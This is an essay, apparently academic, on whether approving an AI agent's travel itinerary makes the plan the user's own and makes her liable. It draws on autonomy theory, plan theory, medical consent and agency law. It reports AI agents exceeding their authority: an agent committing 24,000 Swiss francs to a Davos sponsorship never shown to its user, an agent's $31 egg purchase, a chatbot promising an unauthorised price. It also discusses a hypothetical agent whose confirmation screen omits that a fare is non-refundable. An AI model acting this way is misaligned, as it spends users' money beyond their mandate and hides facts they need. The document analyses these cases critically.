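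Marta has adopted the itinerary. Helen plans to attend the conference, but the itinerary is still only a set of steps that would get her there. If she opens it on Monday evening, sees the flight time and cancels the meeting, she will have adopted most of it too. Adoption can therefore come days after approval, or never. If the agent puts the flight in Helen's calendar, the calendar will warn her about the meeting, so the itinerary will rule out conflicts before she has read it. It's hard to say whether she has adopted it at that point.

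Helen has still accepted the plan in Shapiro's sense, which requires less than adopting it. A person accepts a shared plan if she is committed to doing her part and letting the others do theirs. She need not know what their parts contain, as long as she could find out. Helen lets the agent make the bookings and could open the itinerary at any time.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025), a paper on human responsibility for what AI systems do, would give Helen's click less weight. It says that pressing a start button, for example to set a factory going, arguably resembles activation more than delegation. That seems right about the click by itself, but Helen had already typed a goal and a spending limit, so she had delegated the trip before the itinerary existed.

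Marta read the itinerary carefully, but it listed the price of the flight without mentioning that the fare was non-refundable. The plan she is now following includes a choice she would have rejected had she known.

### Saying yes to one draft

Marta accepted the itinerary, but she didn't choose between hotels. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason to think this matters. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for an autonomous life: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which roughly means that nobody coerces or manipulates the person.

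Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit shows why options are a separate condition of autonomy. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall supposes that the man fell in through bad luck. His mind works well and nobody is controlling him, but the few choices he has left are trivial, so he can't lead his life on his own terms.

A user who gets a single draft isn't in a pit, and Wall doesn't think that more options are always better. Some options tempt people away from what they care about, and people have good reasons to close options off, as they do when they marry. So the agent doesn't have to show Marta forty hotels. But the options have to include some that she thinks are worth pursuing, and it matters whether they really are. Marta had two that differed in a way that mattered to her, a hotel beside the venue with a flight she couldn't cancel and a hotel across town with one she could. Asking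 her only to approve or reject the first leaves out the second.

Wall adds that people express their individuality in choices that have no single right answer. Marta might prefer a free morning in Lisbon or an extra evening at home, and no calculation can determine which is better. If the agent always settles such questions, she gets good trips that reflect less and less of her own judgement.

On Wall's account, people realise autonomy over a whole life or long stretches of it, so one trip can't do much harm of this kind. The objection gets stronger as delegation spreads. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing human-like AI, warns that each act of delegation is small but "the aggregate is a transfer of agency".

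Wall holds that autonomy requires a person to go on making decisions, not only to have freely chosen her way of life. On this view, a user who freely hands over all her decisions would seem to lack autonomy. Wall discusses the question in connection with John Stuart Mill, who condemned polygamous marriage as a form of slavery even though he believed that women entered it freely. Wall does allow for ordinary binding commitments. Letting an agent book one's travel looks like such a commitment, but letting it decide most things would not.

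The drafter also decides what goes into the draft, and the draft works as a default, the outcome that follows unless the person acts. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates how a display can settle a hurried choice. Someone ordering food would, on reflection, choose by protein, vegetables and delivery time. But a large sign shows what is most popular, and the person orders that for fear of missing out. The sign is accurate and removes nothing from the menu. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that users who delegate work don't control the resulting action just because they decide whether to use what the AI produced.

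Drafts may also favor certain kinds of options. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) finds that the choices AI agents made for people were less distinctive and less diverse than the choices people made themselves. Agents that had a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations made more distinctive choices, and in one comparison they picked less popular options than people picked for themselves, but this reduced diversity. A user who only approves what such an agent proposes will probably see fewer unusual options than she would have found alone.

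Users may also approve a plan through acquiescence, going along with it because objecting takes effort or feels out of place. *Situating Vulnerability* describes how framing, sequence and "gentle repetition" can make a course of action feel like the user's own, and concludes that surface consent isn't evidence of autonomy. Some of its cases involve people whose options had already narrowed because of domestic violence or deprivation, which is very different from a manager booking a trip. Still, when users approve nearly everything, an observer can learn very little from an approval about what the user would have chosen.

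### Powers over a draft

The obvious reply is that the user can edit the plan, reject it or ask for alternatives. Users of Claude Code reject a good share of its plans, so they regularly use at least one of these powers. A power can also matter when it isn't used. An editor who prints an article unchanged has still exercised judgement over it, because she could have cut it.

These powers require different things of the user. To reject a plan, she only has to dislike it, but to edit it, she has to know what she wants instead. Marta could not have typed "refundable fare" into the itinerary without suspecting that the fare in it was nonrefundable. She could have asked for alternatives without disliking the plan or knowing what to change, for example by writing, "Show me two other ways to spend the 900 euros, and what each one rules out." She would then have had several plans to choose from instead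 of one to approve, and the refundable fare would probably have come up.

But the user has to think to ask for alternatives, and the agent writes those too. The analysts in the coin-flip experiment always had a second option, yet they mostly took the one the agent favoured. Choosing between options is better than answering yes or no, but the agent that drafts the options still influences the user.

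It is also unclear whether an option counts if the user doesn't know about it. Wall considers someone who believes he has several options, deliberates, and picks the best, which was in fact the only one available. On learning this, the person judges that his choice lacked something. Marta's case is the reverse, because the refundable fare was available and she didn't know. Wall holds that a person's own view of her options matters as well as their actual value, so on his account the fare's availability may not have given Marta all the choice she needed. The power to ask for alternatives is therefore worth more when the draft mentions the options the agent set aside.

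People form some preferences only when they see the options. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), about recommendation systems that serve AI agents, uses this to sort decisions. The agent may decide alone when the user can state her preferences in advance, the stakes are low, and someone can check the result. When people form their preferences by looking at the options, they should evaluate the options themselves. In the many cases between these, the agent makes a shortlist and the user chooses from it. For example, the agent can choose a direct flight under 200 euros alone, but the user should often choose a hotel from a shortlist.

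People seem to make similar distinctions on their own. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) treated how much work an AI should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions as separate questions. They also valued some activities for the experience of taking part. Such a user might let an agent do all the booking but make the choices herself, even where the agent would choose well.

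### Why she can't approve every step

If approving the itinerary didn't make it Marta's own plan because the agent had picked the hotel, she could ask to approve the smaller steps within it too. But every step she approves is also a partial plan. "Book the hotel" leaves open the website, the room, the cancellation terms and the card. "Pay on the hotel's website" leaves open which currency to pay in and whether to add breakfast.

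The series does end. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, break plans down until they reach basic-level actions, which an agent can simply perform without a further plan. For an agent working in a browser, these would be clicks and keystrokes. Suppose, to have some numbers, that the itinerary has five steps, that each of them consists of five smaller steps, and that each of those consists of five basic actions. Approving everything would take

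5 + 25 + 125 = 155

approvals. At the 8 seconds per approval that people needed in one of the experiments on permission prompts, Marta would spend about 21 minutes reading and clicking. And if approval of a single draft falls short of a choice, she would also need to see the alternatives at each step, which means doing the planning herself.

If a plan were a person's own only when she had approved every step, almost no plan would qualify. Marta intends to walk to the departure gate without having planned her route through the airport, and we would still call the walk hers. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes a norm to fill in the details of one's partial plans over time. Such a norm gives the owner of a plan a reason to make sure that its gaps get filled, but it doesn't follow that she must fill each one herself.

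Grosz and Kraus ran into an infinite regress. They wanted a person with a partial plan to count as intending the action only if she is committed to completing the plan. But completing a plan can itself be planned, and if that second plan could be partial, she would need a third plan for completing it, and so on, without ever reaching anything she could do. They block this by requiring her to have a full plan for completing the partial one, though this full plan can be very general. For example, a cook who wants to make an appetizer and hasn't chosen a recipe must have some idea of how to find one, but she might only have decided to call her mother or look in a cookbook.

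### Contracting out part of a plan

Handing a task to somebody else is another way to get a gap filled, and Grosz and Kraus included it in their formal definition of a complete plan, which they call a full individual plan. A person has one if she knows a recipe for the whole task (the steps, and the constraints on them) and has settled each step in one of two ways. Either she intends to do the step herself and has a full plan for it if it is complex, or she contracts it out. Contracting out a step has four conditions:

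- She believes that by doing something, such as paying or asking, she will get the contractor to do the step within the constraints that apply to it.
- She intends to do that thing.
- She intends that the contractor will be able to do the step, so she won't knowingly get in the way.
- If paying or asking is itself a complex job, she has a full plan for it.

In an example from Grosz and Kraus, Dan makes lasagna from his mother's recipe and gets Tony to make the noodles in return for an evening of child care. Dan's plan is complete even if he has no idea how Tony will make the noodles and Tony hasn't worked it out yet. Grosz and Kraus explain that a contractor's plan "is not under the control of the contracting agent". But Dan should help if he can, for instance by finding Tony somewhere to hang the noodles to dry.

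Marta's plan for the conference has the same structure. She packs and travels herself, and she contracts out the booking to the agent by typing an instruction. She must not freeze her card on the day the agent needs it. She doesn't have to know which hotel the agent will pick, and her plan can be complete before the agent has looked at any.

In the model, constraints on the whole plan also apply to its parts. If Marta's plan for the week includes being able to cancel, then the booking must be cancellable too. She believes that her instruction will produce such a booking, but she is mistaken, because she never told the agent that she needed to be able to cancel. Grosz and Kraus allow for such mistakes, since they only require the person to believe that her way of contracting will work. So Marta has a complete plan of her own, but it rests on a false belief about what her instruction would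 achieve.

Contracting requires less of the contractor than collaboration does. Two people with a shared plan must agree on a recipe, and each intends that the other succeed. As a contractor, Tony doesn't have to care whether Dan's dinner turns out well. Likewise, an agent that is only a contractor can book a hotel that meets the stated constraints without considering how the booking affects the rest of Marta's week.

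The definition leaves open whether the contractor's choices belong to the person who hired it. Dan has a complete plan that includes noodles, but if Tony puts spinach in them, the model doesn't determine whether spinach was part of Dan's plan.

### Three accounts, tested on the wrong hotel

A choice in an approved plan might count as the user's own on any of three accounts: it falls within limits she set, she would endorse it if she saw it, or she can still change it. To test these accounts, suppose Marta has accepted an itinerary a month before a conference. The agent books the hotel on Friday and will buy the flight on Monday. The hotel, which is beside the venue, is wrong for her because it rules out the refundable fare.

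| The hotel that the agent booked | Within her limits? | Would she endorse it? | Can she still change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the venue, no cancellation | Yes | No | No |
| Beside the venue, free cancellation until Monday | Yes | No | Until Monday |
| Across town, no cancellation | Yes | Yes | No |

**Limits she set.** This account deals best with the regress, because she approves a rule once and the agent can take any number of steps under it. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that institutions already work this way, ratifying rules and not every single action. They define a delegation envelope, the set of actions that a user or institution has authorised in advance:

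D = {a : S(a) and E(a) and M(a) and I(a)}

An action is inside the agent's envelope if it fits what the person asked for, rests on evidence the agent may use, follows a permitted method and is within the agent's authority. The agent takes actions inside the envelope, asks about those at its edge, and refers those outside it to someone or leaves them alone. In one example, an agent rebooks a company's trips after a meeting has moved. It may rebook a trip by itself only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare increase is below a cap. It may place a hold on a fare and draft a message, but it needs approval to change an international itinerary.

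Marta set one limit, 900 euros, and the hotel beside the venue is within it, so on this account the wrong hotel is part of her plan. That isn't absurd, since someone who tells a friend to pick any restaurant under 30 euros can dislike the restaurant but can hardly complain that the friend ignored her plan. Still, it would be misleading to say that Marta chose the hotel, because the agent chose it from the range she authorised.

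Better limits would have helped, especially limits on combinations. Armesto and Kolb note that an institution can allow two steps separately but forbid them together, as when the same person may not both draft and approve a payment. Marta's budget similarly allows the refundable fare or the hotel beside the venue, but not both. If she had thought to add "I must be able to cancel the flight", that would have settled the choice of hotel as well.

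A missing limit also can't mean that the agent may do anything. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars, for a corporate sponsorship. Applying Bratman's theory, Yao finds that Heyneman's plan covered only the outcome he wanted, and that the sponsorship was a route the agent had selected and "never presented for human uptake". Heyneman apparently named no price, but a general request for access to an event doesn't plausibly include a five-figure payment. On the limits account, some limits must come from what people would ordinarily take such a request to mean, and these are much harder to check than a number.

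On one account, a plan is the user's own if she would endorse it knowing its effects. This gives the right answer about the wrong hotel. Marta would reject that plan if she saw how it left her worse off, so it isn't hers, however many times she clicked to approve it. On this account, a plan can also be the user's own without her approving anything.

The problem is the condition "if she saw it". Marta did see the hotel, on an itinerary beside a total of 750 euros, and she accepted it. She would refuse it if she saw it next to the refundable fare. Whether she endorses the hotel therefore depends on the display, which the agent writes. The account could require that she see every relevant fact and alternative, but then neither she nor the agent could tell in practice which parts of the plan are hers. The agent can only estimate what she would say, and here its estimate was wrong.

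The hotel across town raises another difficulty, since the agent guesses correctly and Marta gets exactly what she would have picked. Wall describes someone whose whole life is like this. He gets what he would choose because he would choose it, but he has no control over whether he gets it. Wall judges that such a life lacks something, and some evidence suggests that users feel the same about individual tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used a general-purpose agent for five tasks. They generally rated its results as successful, yet some regretted that it had acted without their authorisation, which the study calls "delegation regret". This was most pronounced with email, where even students who had explicitly asked for the action expected to approve the final step separately.

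*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) separates the two ideas for shopping agents. Even when a product suits the user perfectly, whether the agent should buy it without asking depends on other things, such as whether she can reverse the purchase and how the price compares with what she usually pays. Endorsement explains why Marta would object to the hotel beside the venue, but it doesn't mean she chose the hotel across town.

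*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats retained authority as central to delegation. A person who records goals for an agent and can revoke or override them is its principal, the party it acts for. If nobody keeps that authority, the agent is autonomous, even if someone owns it. If the same holds for plans, the hotel is part of Marta's plan as long as she can cancel it. The plans people make themselves also usually stand because nobody reconsiders them.

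On this account, the room with free cancellation is part of Marta's own plan over the weekend, but the room without it stops being part of her plan once the agent pays. The second result is hard to accept, because if Marta had booked a non-refundable room herself, it would have remained part of her plan, and probably become a firmer part. So being able to change a choice can't be necessary for owning it.

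It isn't sufficient either. On Saturday, Marta can cancel the room beside the venue, but she doesn't know of any reason to. Shapiro's condition that people could find out what a plan contains doesn't help much, because she wouldn't learn about the refundable fare by rereading the itinerary. She needs the agent to tell her something like "You can cancel this room until Monday. If you keep it, you can't afford a refundable flight." If she reads that and keeps the room anyway, she has decided to keep it, even though the agent picked it.

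## Whether approval makes the user answerable for the result

If Marta's father gets a date for surgery in the week of the conference, the airline will keep the 180 euros she paid for her ticket, even though the agent picked the fare and she would have refused it had she known the terms. People often commit themselves to terms they barely understand, for example when they sign a phone contract. So a person can authorise a plan without it being their own, and Marta can be answerable for a choice she never really made.

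Marta can also be answerable to different people. The airline only needs to know whether the sale stands, but she and the company that made the agent may still disagree about which of them is to blame for the loss.

### Authorising a step and satisfying a rule

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because patients sign forms for treatments that somebody else proposed and that they may not understand. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book on the subject, the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that people use "informed consent" for two different things:

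- **Autonomous authorization.** A person substantially understands what she is agreeing to, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorises someone to go ahead.
- **Effective consent.** A person's agreement satisfies the rules of an institution, which may require a signature, a witness or a day's wait.

Authorisation and effective consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, who is 19 and decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her twin sister. Her state doesn't let people consent to surgery until they are 21, so she has authorised the operation but her consent isn't effective. When hospital staff talk of "consenting the patient" and mean only that they got a signature, the patient has given effective consent without authorising the procedure.

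A patient who authorises a treatment gives the doctor permission to act and takes on responsibility for what follows, and she has to understand that she is doing both. She may carry that responsibility alone or share it, provided that the doctor isn't negligent. A patient who simply submits to a doctor's order hasn't authorised the treatment.

On this account it doesn't matter who made the proposal, so Marta can't escape responsibility just by pointing out that the agent wrote the itinerary. A patient can even authorise her doctor to make all the decisions. Likewise, a user who types "Book whatever you like under 900 euros, and don't ask me" may, by that instruction alone, have authorised a non-refundable fare that she never sees, and so be responsible for it.

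Marta's click on the payment screen was an effective consent because the agent asked at the right moment and she said yes. Whether it was also an autonomous authorization depends on what she understood. She meant to pay the airline 180 euros and nobody pressured her, but she didn't know she would lose the money if she canceled, so she authorized the payment but not that risk. An experienced traveler who knew that such cheap fares are non-refundable would have authorized both with the same click, just as a doctor can consent to a familiar operation without an explanation. The record of the click would be the same in both cases.

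*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) rejects autonomous authorization as the test of consent in clinical research and proposes fairness between the parties instead. By that standard, if the airline published its fare rules and dealt honestly with the order it received, it can reasonably rely on the sale, whatever Marta had in mind.

### What agency law requires people to know

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as a travel agent who books for a client. The client is the principal. The main summary of the US rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Deborah DeMott, who led its drafting as reporter, explains that the law requires more knowledge for some kinds of consent than for others. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes roughly this range:

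| What the client does | Example with a human travel agent | What her consent requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gives authority in advance | "Book my trip for under 900 euros" | It can be general and need not set the terms of each deal |
| Approves an unauthorised act afterwards | Accepts a ticket he bought when she had asked only for prices | She must know all the material facts and approve that particular act |
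| Permits a conflict of interest | Lets him take a commission from the hotel | He must disclose the material facts, and she must consent to a specific deal or type of deal |

Approval after the fact is called ratification. According to the American Law Institute's Restatement, the act then takes effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". Under section 4.06, if the client approved the ticket without knowing a material fact, such as that it was non-refundable, she can dispute that she ratified the purchase. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events.

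DeMott illustrates the rule with a Colorado case from 2008. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for 25,000 dollars without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then received the same sum from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the money, but the court would not assume this without looking further into the facts. Nothing the client had signed indicated that taking the fund's money would approve the lawyer's deal.

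Silence alone doesn't ratify an act, even if the principal knows everything about it. But a court can infer consent from past dealings or from the principal's keeping the benefit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a newspaper columnist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. If a human assistant had bought them without permission, and the columnist had learned the price and eaten them anyway, he would probably have ratified the purchase.

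People sometimes ratify an act only to avoid a bigger loss, and DeMott thinks it can be unfair to treat them as having also forgiven the agent. Suppose a human travel agent bought Marta's ticket without authority, and she kept it because a new one would cost more. The airline could hold her to the sale, but she could still have a complaint against the travel agent.

A confirmation comes before the act, so it resembles authority given in advance, for which the law requires the least knowledge from the person giving it. Ratification, which is approval after the act, is a closer match for agents that buy things unattended overnight and report the purchases in the morning.

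### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

These rules apply to current AI agents only by analogy. Under the Restatement, an agent is a person who agrees to act for the principal and under her control, but a program isn't a person in law and can't take on duties. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Restatement's view that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

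Desai and Riedl also argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents, which they call fundamentally software. They instead use it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and they find computer science has so far neglected the agent's duty of loyalty. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes a human agent's duty of loyalty as one of the highest standards of care the law imposes.

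Treating the agent as a tool can leave the user worse off than if she had hired a person. If a human travel agent exceeds his instructions, the client may be able to refuse the deal, and she has someone to hold to account. If her own software does it, the purchase looks much more like her own act, done with a faulty tool. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, if a company programs its computer to reorder goods when stock runs low, the order counts as the company's. Two programs can even form a contract that no person has reviewed.

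Businesses are in the same position. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which had to answer for a price that its customer-service chatbot had promised, although the airline had not wanted to offer it. No employee had to approve the chatbot's answer. People are often answerable to outsiders because they put the software to work, and confirming its actions adds little to that responsibility.

### The chance to correct an error

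The same act protects people who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's software. It calls such software an "electronic agent", a term that includes an ordinary web shop's ordering system. Section 10, which Arizona enacted as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual undo her own error if the other party's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also meet three conditions:

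- She promptly tells the other party about the error and that she didn't intend the order.
- She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroys it if the other party asks her to.
- She hasn't used it or benefited from it.

Sellers can't remove this protection by contract, but they can avoid it by adding a confirmation screen. Suppose a buyer types 1,000 boxes when she means 100. If the shop accepts the order at once, she can undo it, and the shop may have shipped the goods without making a sale. If the shop first shows her "You are ordering 1,000 boxes" and asks her to confirm, she has had a chance to correct the error and can no longer use this rule. She can still rely on the general law of mistake, but it is less certain to help her. The screen therefore moves much of the risk to the buyer. The drafters intended sellers to have this incentive because the screen also lets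 buyers catch their errors.

The screen produces an effective consent even if the buyer doesn't read it carefully. If she reads it carefully, it also produces an autonomous authorization.

The rule would probably not help Marta even if US law governed her booking, because it applies to errors that an individual makes, and her agent filled in the airline's form. The drafters left errors by software largely to the general law of mistake. If the airline's website showed a page for checking the order, the agent probably clicked through it. A court would then have to decide whether that page counts as a chance to correct the error when only her agent opened it.

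### A ruling on shopping agents

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US appeals court considered who acts when an agent shops. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy products. Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban, concluding that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person", the judges wrote, as reported in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026).

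The conclusion depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that the result could differ for an agent that runs on its maker's servers. The ruling also came at a preliminary stage, covers only the hacking laws, and leaves open claims based on contracts or on harm to others.

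The court did not decide who pays for a mistaken purchase. An article in the National Law Review lists liability for an agent's unauthorised purchases among the unsettled issues, along with whether a website's terms apply to a user who never saw them. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose users to criminal charges, but noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

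Wu proposes asking whose errand the agent was running. The agent's maker should normally share the user's permission to use a website while the agent carries out her task, but lose it if the maker uses her session for its own purposes. Wu's proposal concerns access to websites, but he notes that agency law also divides responsibility between user and provider by whose errand it was. If Marta's agent picked a hotel because the hotel paid the agent's maker a commission, the maker would have to answer for that. The non-refundable fare is harder to blame on the maker by this test, because the agent was trying to do what she asked.

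Companies that make agents expect users to keep watching them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since replaced, describes confirmations and watch mode but warns that they "don't eliminate all risks". It advises users to monitor the agent and avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything". This advice doesn't determine who is liable for a mistake, but a company could cite it to argue that a user was careless.

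### Blame for the person who clicked

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. She compares the nearest human operator, whose blame protects the system and its makers, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Confirmations can make users seem responsible for choices they had little control over. The agent searches, compares and chooses, then asks the user one question at the end and logs her approval. That log is much stronger evidence of her consent than of her control. A digitally signed purchase mandate would strengthen the evidence of consent without giving her any more say over the choice. In Anthropic's test, paid testers approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands, so a company that relies on such approvals can predict that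 many of them will be mistakes.

Faden and Beauchamp noticed something similar in medicine, where institutions mostly regulate what the person asking for consent must do, because they can check that more easily than what the patient understood. Courts also need a usable way to assign responsibility for injuries. The resulting rules can serve both purposes without making the decision any more the patient's own.

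The reply is that the user has real power because she can refuse. The agent can't pay until she agrees, and refusing takes one click, so if she approves, she should answer for the result. If approval carried no responsibility, she would also have little reason to read the screen. This is convincing for some steps. If the Lisbon user wants her boss to hear first but approves a message to her colleagues after seeing its text and recipients, she can't reasonably blame the agent.

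The reply is weaker when the screen leaves out the fact that would have made her refuse, because she can stop the payment but has no reason to. The objection is strongest in these cases, but it doesn't show that confirmations are useless. Approving a payment can still make her responsible for it if the screen gives her the facts.

### A fare that Marta misunderstood

Suppose the agent had read the airline's rules, which allow passengers to change the date for a fee but give no refund. The agent could have asked Marta to confirm in different ways:

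| What the screen showed | What Marta believed | Did she authorise the risk of losing the 180 euros? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay 180 euros to the airline?" | She hadn't thought about refunds | No |
| "180 euros, changes allowed. Pay?" | She could get her money back | No, she misunderstood a true statement |
| "180 euros. No refund if you cancel. A refundable ticket costs 340. Pay?" | She would lose the money if she cancelled | Yes |

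The airline would probably keep the money in all three cases, since it published its rules and received a valid order. The cases differ in how much Marta and the agent's maker are each to blame.

In the middle case, a defender of confirmations could point out that Marta could have asked what "changes allowed" meant, and that only she knew about her father. The objector would answer that the phrase sounds reassuring and gave her no reason to ask, while the agent had the full rules and left out the part that mattered. Both are partly right, because Marta knew why she might cancel and the agent had the information about what cancelling would cost. The confirmation was the last good opportunity to combine those facts.

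The agent could have done that more easily. It didn't need to know about the surgery, because almost any traveller would want to know that a ticket is non-refundable, and it could have said so in a few words. The Restatement applies a similar standard to consent to a conflict of interest, requiring a human agent to disclose facts that he should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. Most of the blame in the middle case therefore belongs to the company that designed the screen, and some to Marta for not mentioning that she might cancel. If the problem had been unusual, such as an allergy to feather pillows, Marta would have been responsible for mentioning it.

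How much the screen should explain also depends on whether the user can undo the step. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that irreversible tasks need stricter "liability firebreaks" than reversible ones. These are barriers that limit how far responsibility spreads. A refundable ticket needs less explanation, because Marta can correct a misunderstanding later.

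If Marta approved the last screen, she is answerable for the result even though the agent chose the fare, because she knew the risk and the alternative. She would usually be answerable even if she clicked without reading, since she should take a few seconds to read a clear warning about a rare and important payment. But if it was her fortieth prompt that afternoon, the company that designed the prompts shares the blame for her inattention.
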